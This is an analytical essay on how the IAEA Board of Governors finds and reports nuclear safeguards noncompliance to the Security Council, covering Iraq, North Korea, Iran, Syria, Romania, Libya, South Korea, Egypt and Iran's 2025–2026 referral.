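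The agency's final assessment, in December 2015, did not fully support either the accusation or the denial. It found that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear weapons until the end of 2003 and had done some work afterwards, but had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills. The agency had no credible sign of such work after 2009.

For years Iran could not see much of the evidence against it. In May 2008 the IAEA reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. ElBaradei pressed the governments concerned to allow this. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, was among those who thought the agency was relying too heavily on intelligence it could not authenticate.

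The criticism has merit, because examiners cannot test the paper or ink of an electronic copy, and Iran could not point out errors in a document it had not read. The suppliers also had a reason for secrecy, because the files might have revealed who leaked them. Agreement among ten governments is also weaker evidence than it seems if much of their information came from one source, as nearly all the American intelligence on Iraq's mobile laboratories did. The final assessment is more persuasive than the original files mainly because it also draws on Iran's admissions and the agency's interviews.

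### What makes intelligence usable

Corroboration helps most when it is a different kind of evidence, collected by someone else. In 2008 the IAEA received information that a building in Syria, which Israel had bombed the year before, had been a nuclear reactor. Samples that inspectors took at the site that June contained particles of processed uranium. Agreement among several informants is much less useful unless someone has traced where each of them got the story.

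Disclosure to the accused matters because the accused often holds the records that would settle the question. Iraq could answer the charge about the tubes because it knew the specifics and had the paperwork, but it could not answer claims from an unnamed engineer. An accusing government can't always hand over a document or name a source, but it can usually describe the place, equipment or purchase that worries it in enough detail for the other side to reply.

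Governments can better judge how much weight to put on a conclusion when they know how confident the analysts are. In 2011 the IAEA reported that the Syrian building was "very likely" to have been a reactor. This wording left room for error, but it was still enough for the Board to find Syria in noncompliance. Powell, by contrast, presented as "facts" some conclusions in which the intelligence agencies had recorded only moderate confidence.

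These conditions are easier to meet when an agency stands between the government with the intelligence and the governments that will vote. Blix stressed that intelligence services must protect their sources, and that information given to inspectors has to stay with very few people. A government speaking to the Security Council can't limit its audience that way, so it will hold back the details that would let others test its claims. It can give more of those details to an inspectorate in confidence. If the tip is good, the inspectors may find their own evidence, which they can show to the accused and to everyone else.

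## How the International Atomic Energy Agency finds and refers noncompliance

IAEA inspectors can check a tip and find solid evidence of their own, but they cannot rule that a state has broken its obligations. The 35 governments on the agency's Board decide whether it has, and whether to take the case to the Security Council. Between 1991 and 2011 the Board reported six states to the Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. It also criticized South Korea and Egypt for undeclared nuclear work but reported neither. A former head of the agency's safeguards department has accused the Board of inconsistency.

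### What the Statute requires

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy at once any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report it to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

The article covers the finding of noncompliance in half a clause, although every later step depends on it. It does not define noncompliance, set a standard of proof or give a deadline for the report. If the state does not correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for materials and equipment back. The agency's full membership can also suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds majority if the Board recommends it. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA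 and Non-Compliance Reporting*, explains that the Board tends to avoid these penalties because the state might respond by leaving the agency. The Board's main means of pressure is therefore its report to the Council.

The article is vague partly because it predates the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and was written for projects in which the agency itself supplied a country with nuclear help. The NPT gave inspectors a much bigger job by requiring states without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under safeguards, the agency's system of inspections and accounting.

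Article III.B.4 gives the agency another way to bring a matter to the Council. If the agency's work raises questions within the Council's competence, it "shall notify" the Council, even if nobody has found a breach. Findlay thinks this could suit a case with strong suspicions but no firm proof, or one in which a state leaves the NPT to build weapons.

Neither article contains the word "refer". According to Findlay, the agency's lawyers dislike the word because it implies that the Board hands the case over. The inspectors continue to work on the case, and the Council usually asks them for more reports.

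### "Shall" and "may"

The safeguards agreements that states sign under the NPT follow a 1972 model, whose wording is looser than the Statute's. Under paragraph 19, if the Board finds that the agency cannot rule out diversion (the use of nuclear material for weapons), it "may" make the reports that Article XII.C describes. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

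UNIDIR takes "may" to mean that the Board can choose whether to report. Carlson (2022) disagrees in *IAEA safeguards*, relying on a 1984 history of the negotiations by American participants. The negotiators doubted that the agency could ever prove diversion, since inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb, so they wanted the Board to be able to act when serious suspicion remained. On this reading, "may" adds to the Board's powers, and the Board must still report any noncompliance it finds. Carlson thinks the evidence should show that diversion is more likely than not.

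Carlson has the better argument. The paragraph was meant to let the Board act without proof, so it was probably not also meant to let the Board ignore a proven violation. But up to 2011 the Board never had to choose between the two readings, because it reported every state that it formally found in noncompliance and made no finding when it did not want to report a state.

### The majority the Board needs

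Each Board member has one vote. Article VI.E of the Statute requires a two-thirds majority for the amount of the budget and any other questions the Board chooses to add. Everything else needs a simple majority of those present and voting. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* add a few items to the two-thirds list, including the appointment of the director general and changes to the rules themselves. Noncompliance is not on that list, so a simple majority can find noncompliance and refer it.

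Abstentions do not count as votes, and a tie defeats the proposal. If all 35 members attended and 20 abstained, a vote of 8 to 7 would be enough to find a state in noncompliance. Actual margins have been much wider. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in 2005 by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, which would also have met a two-thirds rule.

The agency's full membership elects 22 of the 35 Board members, with seats for each region. The outgoing Board picks the other 13 from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so the main nuclear powers keep their seats. The voting rules don't require a member to abstain when the Board considers that member's own case. The UN Charter has such a rule for some Security Council decisions, although Council members rarely follow it.

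### How a case gets to the Board

The process Findlay describes is much less mechanical than a literal reading of Article XII.C, under which inspectors would report every violation and the director general would forward every report. Inspectors work in teams with analysts and report to the head of the safeguards department. Every month the department head gives the director general a list of discrepancies, most of them caused by things like broken equipment. Officials try to settle a problem quietly with the state before they involve the Board. This protects a state that has made an honest mistake, or the agency if the mistake is its own.

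Agency staff exercise a good deal of judgement before any government votes. The North Korean case began with a mismatch of 60 grams of nuclear material, below the 100 grams that the agency technically counted as a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, then an inspector, suspected there was more and thought the director general should know. His colleagues debated the matter at some length before they told the director general.

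The secretariat used to include its own finding on compliance when it reported a state to the Board. On 30 March 1993, for example, Director General Hans Blix cited North Korea for noncompliance shortly before the Board made the same finding (Hibbs 2011, *Reporting to the Board of Governors*).

This changed with Iran in 2003. The Bush administration wanted Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, to use the word "non-compliance" because it expected the word to trigger a referral. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran and preferred to wait. ElBaradei asked the agency's lawyers, who told him he could choose his words and that "breach" meant the same thing. His November 2003 report described Iran's "breaches of its obligation to comply". According to the Arms Control Association, the secretariat did not use "non-compliance" in any of the cases that followed.

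Findlay approves of leaving the word "noncompliance" out of the agency's reports, because this makes governments responsible for the verdict and keeps the staff out of politics. But Iran later used the omission to argue that its referral had no legal basis, since the inspectors had never concluded that it was in noncompliance. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department when ElBaradei wrote the report on Iran, replies in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that the report on Libya also avoided the word, even though Libya had admitted to a secret weapons programme.

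### A term without a definition

Deciding whether a state is in noncompliance is one of the agency's hardest tasks because the term has no established definition, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). The Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* reports that some Board members were informally discussing guidelines in 2009, but Carlson still found no accepted definition in 2022.

At least three definitions of noncompliance are in use. The secretariat's glossary, which the Board did not write, defines it as any violation of a safeguards agreement. Carlson reserves the term for a material breach, meaning a violation of something essential to the agreement's purpose, such as diverting material to weapons or refusing to cooperate to the point where the agency cannot do its job. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Staying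 Credible* that Board members have in practice asked whether a case has implications for international peace and security, and so whether the Council needs to know about it.

The same conduct can meet one of these definitions but not another. A laboratory that forgets to declare a few grams of uranium has violated its country's agreement, but the violation is probably not material and does not endanger peace.

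Jenkins's account of the Board's habits is convincing, but it is weaker as a reading of the Statute. Article III.B.4 already covers questions of peace and security, so Article XII.C would add little if noncompliance meant only violations that threaten peace. The Board would also be making much the same judgement that the Council must make before it can impose sanctions.

Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013) objects more basically that the Board has no authority to interpret the Statute or the safeguards agreements, or to decide how far the agency may investigate. The objection matters most for weapons research that involves no nuclear material, where the agency's mandate is in dispute. But the Board can't find noncompliance without taking some view of what the agreement requires. The International Court of Justice could settle the question,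 since the Statute allows disputes about its meaning to go there. The Board can also ask the court for an opinion if the General Assembly authorizes it. UNIDIR's accounts of the cases mention neither step.

### The six states it reported

UNIDIR lists the Board's decisions and the Council's responses. The vote on Iran comes from Langenbach, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

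| State | Main evidence | Board's decision | Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret nuclear work that inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War | Finding and referral by vote, July 1991 | Resolution 707, August 1991 |
| Romania | Its own admission of a small experiment in 1985 | Statement by the chair, without a resolution; reported for information, June 1992 | None |
| North Korea | Samples that contradicted its declaration, and its refusal of an inspection | Finding and referral by vote, April 1993 | Resolution 825, May 1993; sanctions in 2006 |
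| Libya | Its own admission of a secret enrichment programme | Finding, reported for information, March 2004 | Statement by the Council's president, April 2004 |
| Iran | Undeclared nuclear work and a history of concealment | Finding in September 2005 (22 for, 1 against, 12 abstentions); referral in February 2006 | Resolution 1696, July 2006 |
| Syria | Samples and other information about a bombed building | Finding and referral by vote, June 2011 | None |

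In Iraq's case, the Security Council acted before the agency's Board referred the country for noncompliance. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) recounts that before the Gulf War, Iraq had set up a covert weapons programme, partly next to research sites that the agency was inspecting. In April 1991 the Council ordered Iraq to disarm and gave the inspectors powers that went beyond Iraq's safeguards agreement. They began work in May, and by July the secretariat had enough evidence to report noncompliance, which the Board then referred to the Council.

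Romania and Libya reported their own violations. In May 1992, Romania's new government told the agency that scientists under the old regime had experimented with reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The new government asked for a special inspection to confirm this. Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its banned weapons programmes, and disclosed more than a decade of work on enriching uranium. The Board reported both states to the Council "for information purposes only".

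Libya benefited from its confession. The Board commended it for cooperating, the Security Council's president welcomed its decision, and the United States began lifting sanctions within weeks. In January 2008, Libya took an elected seat on the Council. Goldschmidt uses the case to argue that a referral need not be a punishment.

In 1993, the Board found North Korea in noncompliance and referred it to the Security Council in a single resolution, after the country refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites. The Council responded with a resolution the next month, but the United States took over the negotiations and reached a deal in 1994 to freeze the reactor programme. The deal collapsed in 2002, and the Board reported North Korea again in February 2003. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

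The Board took more than two and a half years to act on the Syrian case. When the secretariat reported the uranium particles in November 2008, Board members disagreed about what to do and passed no resolution. In June 2011, after the director general had concluded that the bombed building was very likely a reactor, the Board found Syria in noncompliance for building it without telling the agency and referred the case to the Security Council. The Council passed no resolution, and by 2020 Syria had still not let inspectors into the other places they wanted to see.

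The Board considered eight cases, counting South Korea and Egypt. Only two of them, the North Korean and Egyptian cases, came from the agency's standard safeguards work. UNIDIR finds that three states reported themselves, and that outside information prompted the cases against Iraq, Iran and Syria.

### The delay over Iran

ElBaradei's November 2003 report described years of concealed nuclear work in Iran. The Board did not find Iran in noncompliance until September 2005, and waited until February 2006 to refer the case to the Security Council.

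The first delay resulted from a bargain. In October 2003 the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom went to Tehran, where Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium and to accept stricter inspections. Goldschmidt explains that the Europeans were understood to have promised in return not to seek a referral that November. Jenkins says almost all Board members were content with this.

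The arrangement broke down in June 2004, when Iran announced that it would start producing centrifuges again. The Paris Agreement of November 2004 restored the suspension, but that deal collapsed in August 2005, when Iran restarted a plant that converts uranium into the feed material for enrichment. The Europeans drafted a resolution that included a referral, but removed the referral because Russia, China and others wanted more time for diplomacy. The weaker text, which the Board adopted on 24 September, cited both Article XII.C and Article III.B.4 and left the timing of the report to a later meeting.

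Iran's breaches justified the finding, but the failed negotiations determined its timing. The Board had known the most damaging facts for almost two years. In that time, the agency had made some progress on the open questions, and its samples tended to support Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched uranium traces had come from abroad. The Board made the finding only after Iran ended a suspension that was voluntary and not legally binding.

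Iran also put pressure on countries that had supported the resolution. By 19 October, according to Langenbach, it had banned imports from several of them.

### South Korea and Egypt

In August 2004 South Korea told the agency that its scientists had enriched tiny amounts of uranium with lasers in 2000. It disclosed this while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. The agency learned that scientists had also separated plutonium and produced uranium metal without declaring either. The secretariat's report suggested that some South Korean officials had at first tried to hide the work. The government said it had known nothing about the experiments and began a large diplomatic campaign to convince others that this was true.

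On 26 November the Board decided not to adopt a resolution. Its chair said the failures were of "serious concern", but welcomed South Korea's cooperation and noted that the quantities were small.

Egypt's case followed three months later, after inspectors noticed published papers describing work they had not known about. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of a uranium compound, several kilograms of uranium metal and some fuel rods containing enriched uranium. Until about 2003, its scientists had also run experiments in which they irradiated uranium and thorium and then dissolved the irradiated material. Egypt said it had misunderstood its obligations. The Board again passed no resolution, and this time it did not ask for the secretariat's report to be made public.

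Goldschmidt considers both to be clear cases of noncompliance. In his view, the papers Egyptian scientists published on some of the work do not excuse it, because any state could then excuse a secret experiment by publishing a paper about it. He also rejects the argument that the amounts were trivial, because Iran had tested its centrifuges with only 1.6 kilograms of uranium gas and everyone considered that important.

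Goldschmidt also suspects that politics influenced the Board's decision on South Korea. In November 2004 the Board had still not made a finding against Iran, whose violations were far worse, so a finding against South Korea would have looked absurd. South Korea was also taking part in the talks on North Korea's weapons. The Board's leniency then became a precedent for Egypt. If he is right, the bargain with Iran affected the outcomes for both South Korea and Egypt.

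The Board's defenders reply that the cases were different. Jenkins counts five cases in which the Board found noncompliance and reported it. He lists features of those cases, including concealment, deliberate failure to declare material, and some reason to suspect that the state wanted the ability to make weapons material. The Board saw no sign that South Korea's government had such an aim, and the experiments had stopped. Carlson agrees that a failure to declare material does not always amount to noncompliance, but he would presume the worst until the state showed otherwise. He thinks poor training and weak regulation explained a good deal of what happened in both countries.

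Later events mostly support the defenders. By 2007 the agency had concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use, and a year later it considered the questions about Egypt resolved. Goldschmidt himself accepts that neither country resembled Iran, because he saw no military involvement or policy of concealment in either.

South Korea's case is much closer to Romania's than to Iran's. The Romanian and South Korean governments both voluntarily disclosed small laboratory experiments and said the people now in charge were not responsible. South Korea's work was, if anything, more varied. Yet the Board reported Romania's case to the Council and not South Korea's, and differences in gravity and cooperation don't explain why. One possible reason is that Romania's leaders were blaming a fallen regime, so a report would not hurt them, while South Korea's were in office and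 lobbying hard against one.

If the Board had reported South Korea to the Security Council for information only, it would have treated the country as it had treated Romania and Libya. Even Jenkins thinks this would have been better for the system, although he doubts that the Board did any harm by not reporting.

### Is this route less political?

Governments on the Board have rarely argued about the facts, which is one improvement over a state's complaint. According to UNIDIR, no member state openly challenged the secretariat's technical findings in any of the eight cases, even when members disagreed about what to do. Iran is at least a partial exception, since it dismissed some of the evidence against it as forged. But the other governments argued far less about the facts than governments did over Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022.

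The 2005 vote on Iran did not follow alliances closely either. India voted in favor, although Iran had counted on its support. Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa abstained. Iran belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that had tended to sympathize with it, but Venezuela cast the only vote against the resolution, and the group's other members on the Board supported it or abstained.

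Some evidence points the other way. The Board traditionally decides by consensus, and before 2005 it had voted on a resolution only twice in about twenty years. Findlay's chart of the votes on Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria shows that support for finding noncompliance fell steadily. He sees this as a sign of politicization, caused largely by a split between Western and non-aligned states. His article for the Arms Control Association adds that the later cases were more technical and the evidence more ambiguous, so some governments may have abstained because they were unsure. UNIDIR says overwhelming majorities supported every finding. That fairly describes the votes cast in 2005 but is less accurate for the whole Board, since 13 of its 35 members did not vote for the resolution. Hibbs heard in 2011 that the resolution on Syria was a dry run for others on North Korea and Iran, which suggests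 that its supporters were not thinking only of Syria.

The Board has also had an easier job than the Council in one respect, because all eight states had signed the comprehensive safeguards agreements that the NPT requires of countries without nuclear weapons. The permanent members of the Security Council accept safeguards only under voluntary agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, accept them only on particular items. Hibbs explains that when Arab states asked the agency to report on Israel's nuclear capabilities, the director general could tell them very little because most of the facilities were not open to inspection. So the Board's record doesn't show how it would treat a great power.

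The agency's procedure has limited the role of politics without eliminating it. Governments have mostly accepted the inspectors' findings, but have used their discretion over whether to call them noncompliance and when to report them to the Security Council. The procedure therefore helps an innocent state, whose accusers have to convince the inspectors, more than it helps a state that wants a proven violation punished promptly.

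### Proposals to make findings more automatic

Goldschmidt proposed that whenever the director general sends the Board a special report on one country's safeguards, the Board should treat it as a report of noncompliance unless it explicitly says otherwise, even if it does not use the word. He also wanted the Board to retroactively find South Korea and Egypt in noncompliance and to report both to the Council for information only.

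Even then, the Board could decline to make a formal finding, but it would have to do so openly, with the secretariat's conclusion on record. The risk is that officials would avoid special reports and mention violations only in the agency's annual safeguards review, which the public cannot read in full. Goldschmidt thinks this unlikely, because a cover-up would ruin the agency's credibility if the violation turned out to be part of a weapons programme. He may be too confident, since officials already settle many problems quietly and the change would give them another reason to.

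Hibbs discusses having the director general make the finding, as Blix did in 1993, with the Board confirming it. A technical verdict would look less partisan, and governments might find it easier to agree on. Jenkins replies that directors general have political views too. ElBaradei openly opposed a finding against Iran in September 2005, and Jenkins thinks Iran would have avoided one if ElBaradei had made the decision.

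An international commission on nuclear disarmament proposed in 2009 that the agency apply only technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Council. Carlson wants the agency and its members to agree on what noncompliance means. Jenkins thinks a precise definition would be dangerous, because a majority could use it to excuse a serious violation that its drafters had not foreseen. He would rather have the Board follow its own precedents, much as judges follow case law. Findlay also doubts that definitions would settle ambiguous cases and wants the Board to keep its flexibility.

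Precedents help only if people know the reasons for them, and Jenkins concedes that the Board does not explain why it makes or declines to make a finding. Requiring the Board to publish its reasons would be a modest reform and would preserve its discretion. Under that rule, the Board would have had to explain in 2004 why South Korea deserved different treatment from Romania.

Most ambitiously, Goldschmidt proposed that the Security Council adopt a general resolution, binding on all states and naming none. It would require any state that the agency found in noncompliance, and that did not fully cooperate, to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. Another resolution would declare that giving notice of withdrawal from the NPT after such a finding is a threat to peace. Like the British plan of 1969 for biological weapons, this would commit the Council in advance, so that no permanent member could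 later shield a particular ally. But each finding would then carry an immediate penalty, and a Board that already hesitates to make findings might hesitate longer.

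## Iran, 2025 to 2026: an agency referral and a divided Council

The IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. In the meantime, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, inspectors lost track of its uranium, and the permanent members of the Council disagreed over whether UN sanctions on Iran were in force. The Council discussed the referral on 27 October 2026 but has so far adopted no new measures.

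### Uranium at three undeclared sites

The case began with uranium particles, produced by human processing, at places in Iran that the government had never declared. In November 2024 the Board asked the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. His report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concluded that three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had been part of an undeclared, organized nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s.

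Iran used Turquzabad to store nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018, and the agency does not know where it was taken afterwards. The agency also could not account for some of the uranium from experiments at an Iranian laboratory in the 1990s. Iran answered that it had declared everything it was required to.

None of this showed that Iran was building a bomb in 2025, since much of the suspect work was more than twenty years old. The agency complained mainly that since 2019 Iran had cleaned up sites, given explanations that did not fit the evidence, and refused to say where the missing items were. Grossi was also worried that Iran was openly producing highly enriched uranium, which no other state without nuclear weapons was doing.

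The Board acted twelve days later, in a resolution also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It found that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 were noncompliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. It used its other legal bases too, finding that the agency could not rule out diversion, which is the test in Iran's safeguards agreement, and that the case raised questions for the Council under Article III.B.4. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) gives the vote as 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against.

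As in 2005, the Board made the finding and put off the referral. The United States and Iran were holding talks, which the Board supported in its resolution, and the Board said it would address the "timing and content" of its report to the Council later. It called that report "required", which bears on the old argument about "shall" and "may". The Board apparently thought it had to report Iran but could choose when.

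### The bombing and the missing stockpile

On the day of the vote, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined. In twelve days the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

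The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent before the attacks. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that Iran's stock would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it has not been able to check.

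Iran responded to the strikes with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until the country's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions were met. The IAEA (2025) described the law in a report that September. The report also quotes earlier resolutions by the agency's member states, under which any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter and the agency's Statute. Iran and the agency did agree on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran formally cancelled this agreement in November 2025, after the Board passed another resolution criticizing Iran.

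### Snapback

In 2015, Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which included a mechanism known as snapback. If a participant triggered it, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep the relief. A permanent member can usually veto sanctions, but under snapback it could only veto the relief.

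France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback in August 2025. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its safeguards obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that a resolution to keep sanctions relief got only four votes on 19 September, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. A later attempt also failed. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September and restored the web page of the 1737 Committee, which oversees them and is named after the resolution that created it.

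Russia and China maintain that nobody validly triggered snapback, that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, and that the Council has finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. France replies that the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions relief and refused. France has the stronger argument, since the mechanism required only that no resolution to keep the relief pass. Russia and China also voted for the resolution of 19 September, which somewhat weakens their position, although they may have done so only as a precaution.

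Snapback was closer to a state complaint than to an agency referral. Three governments started it on their own authority, and the IAEA's Board had no part in the decision. But the governments could draw on IAEA reports as well as their own intelligence. The British delegate later told the Council that more than 60 of these reports over six years had detailed Iran's nuclear escalation.

The designers of snapback also got the permanent members to agree to the penalty in advance, which solved a problem that had defeated the British plan of 1969 for biological weapons. As a result, Russia and China could not stop the Secretariat from listing the sanctions again. But the two countries have refused to recognize the committee that oversees the sanctions. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, reports that this has effectively blocked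 the committee's work.

### War, and a second resolution

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the strikes hit nuclear facilities. On 10 July the UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Council that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" as a result, according to the automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. The agency no longer had an unbroken record of what Iran has and where at any declared nuclear facility in the country. The loss covered enriched uranium, centrifuges and their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The agency did not think it could restore the record.

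On 10 June, during a fragile ceasefire, the Board passed a resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The Board again told Iran to account for its uranium and let inspectors in, and again put off the referral. A week later the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad. They agreed that Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and that the two sides would try to reach a full agreement within 60 days. By July France was accusing Iran of breaking the memorandum by attacking ships, and the 60 days ran out in mid-August.

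The Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025 and reaffirmed that finding a year later. The 2025 resolution "finds" noncompliance, while the 2026 resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only "recalls" the same failures, cites the same report from May 2025, and regrets that Iran has not put them right "over the past 12 months". Some accounts date the finding differently. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) places it in June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) refers to findings in both years.

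Iran blames the attacks for its alleged violations, but the Board made its finding the day before the first attack. The 2026 resolution lists Iran's refusal of access to the bombed sites among its failures to remedy its noncompliance, but makes no separate finding about that refusal. The Board's formal case therefore rests on old uranium traces, while most of the alarm in 2026 was about the missing stockpile.

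### The referral of September 2026

The sponsors, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, told the Board in September 2026 that it was time to refer Iran to the Security Council. Their statement, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), lists five occasions when the Board had put off the referral, first when it made the finding and then in September and November 2025 and March and June 2026. They said the Board had given Iran a chance to cooperate each time, and that Iran had not let inspectors into any nuclear facility in the latest quarter.

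The Board adopted the referral on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. One of its 35 members did not vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*. The resolution asked Grossi to send the Council and the General Assembly his latest report and the earlier resolutions, and to keep reporting every quarter. It needed only a simple majority of those voting. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, mistakenly says in *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) that the resolution needed two-thirds of the Board's members, which would have been 24 votes, one more than it received.

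Romania, which the Board had itself reported to the Council in 1992, was among the cosponsors.

### Did the attacks make inspection impossible?

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The sponsors replied in a second statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They accepted that safety concerns had affected inspectors' work, but quoted the agency's assurance that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out. They added that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

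This does not fully answer Iran, because the danger of another air raid is neither a technical nor a nuclear problem. In the week of the vote, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. President Donald Trump had said that he might attack nuclear sites again. The United States was therefore one of the four governments demanding that inspectors go in and also one of the two most likely to bomb the sites they would visit.

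Iran's argument is weaker for sites that nobody bombed. FDD reports that Iran allowed visits to several of these until late 2025 and then stopped them. Iran could also have sent the agency written information about its uranium without letting anyone in. It may fear that its enemies would use such information to choose targets, which could explain why it has not disclosed where the Isfahan plant is. But the fear of being bombed does not explain why, between 2019 and May 2025, Iran failed to account for the uranium traces.

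Esmaeil Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, said there was no basis for a referral because Iran had never been in noncompliance and the attacks had caused the situation. He also complained that the Board demanded compliance without acknowledging the attacks. The first objection is wrong because the Board found Iran in noncompliance before the attacks. The second is stronger, since the June 2026 resolution criticizes Iran for a year without access but does not mention that the sites had been bombed.

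### Was the referral lawful, or political?

On the day of the vote, Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicizing a technical matter.

The legal objection is hard to sustain. The Statute requires the Board to report any noncompliance it finds, and the Board had found noncompliance by a valid vote. The dispute with the West over snapback does not affect this duty, which comes from the Statute and not from Resolution 2231.

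The charge of politicization is partly right. The Board had a lot of room for choice, since the referral could wait fifteen months, even though the sponsors presented it as a duty. The sponsors also wanted it to put pressure on Iran, and FDD praised it for sending "a clear political message". As in 2005, diplomacy seems to have influenced the timing more than any new discovery about the old sites.

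The evidence came from the agency's own inspectors, who had investigated the sites for years, and the Board's finding followed their report closely. Support on the Board grew from 19 votes to 23 over the fifteen months, despite the attacks on Iran, though this may partly reflect changes in the Board's membership. Russia and China had abstained on the finding of 2005 and voted against this one. Their relations with the West had changed a great deal in between, so politics may explain their votes at least as well as it explains the sponsors'.

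### The same majority, with different results

Russia and China had been trying for months to keep Iran off the Council's agenda. Before a meeting on 9 June 2026, Russia argued that there were no grounds for a briefing on the sanctions committee and asked for a vote on whether to meet. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records 11 votes in favor and 2 against, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Because the vote was procedural, the meeting went ahead. The same thing happened on 10 July.

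On 17 September, eight days after the referral, the United States asked the Council to renew the mandate of a panel of experts meant to help the committee monitor the sanctions. The draft again got 11 votes in favour, with 2 against and 2 abstentions. This time the question was substantive, so the votes against, from Russia and China, were vetoes and the draft failed.

| Date | Body | Question | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
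|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Board | Find Iran in noncompliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Adopted |
| 9 June 2026 | Council | Hold a meeting | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| 10 June 2026 | Board | Repeat the demands on Iran | 21 | 3 | 10 | Adopted |
| 10 July 2026 | Council | Hold a meeting | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| 9 September 2026 | Board | Refer Iran to the Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Adopted |
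| 17 September 2026 | Council | Renew the panel of experts | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

The veto was about the disputed sanctions, not the referral itself, but it shows the opposition a proposal based on the referral would face. It also deprived the Council of a source of evidence. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, the American delegate accused Russia and China of trying to suppress reporting on their own dealings with Iran, and said the United States would give up on the panel and concentrate on getting the committee a chair. Russia and China considered the panel unlawful because they think the sanctions have ended. Still, the panel's job was to investigate and report, so their veto is hard to reconcile with their complaint eight days earlier that the West was politicizing a technical matter.

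In June Liberia had suggested getting around the deadlock by having the Council ask the Secretary-General for temporary reports by UN staff while members argued about the committee. The Council would still have had to make the request, and Russia and China were unlikely to accept anything that treated the sanctions as still in force.

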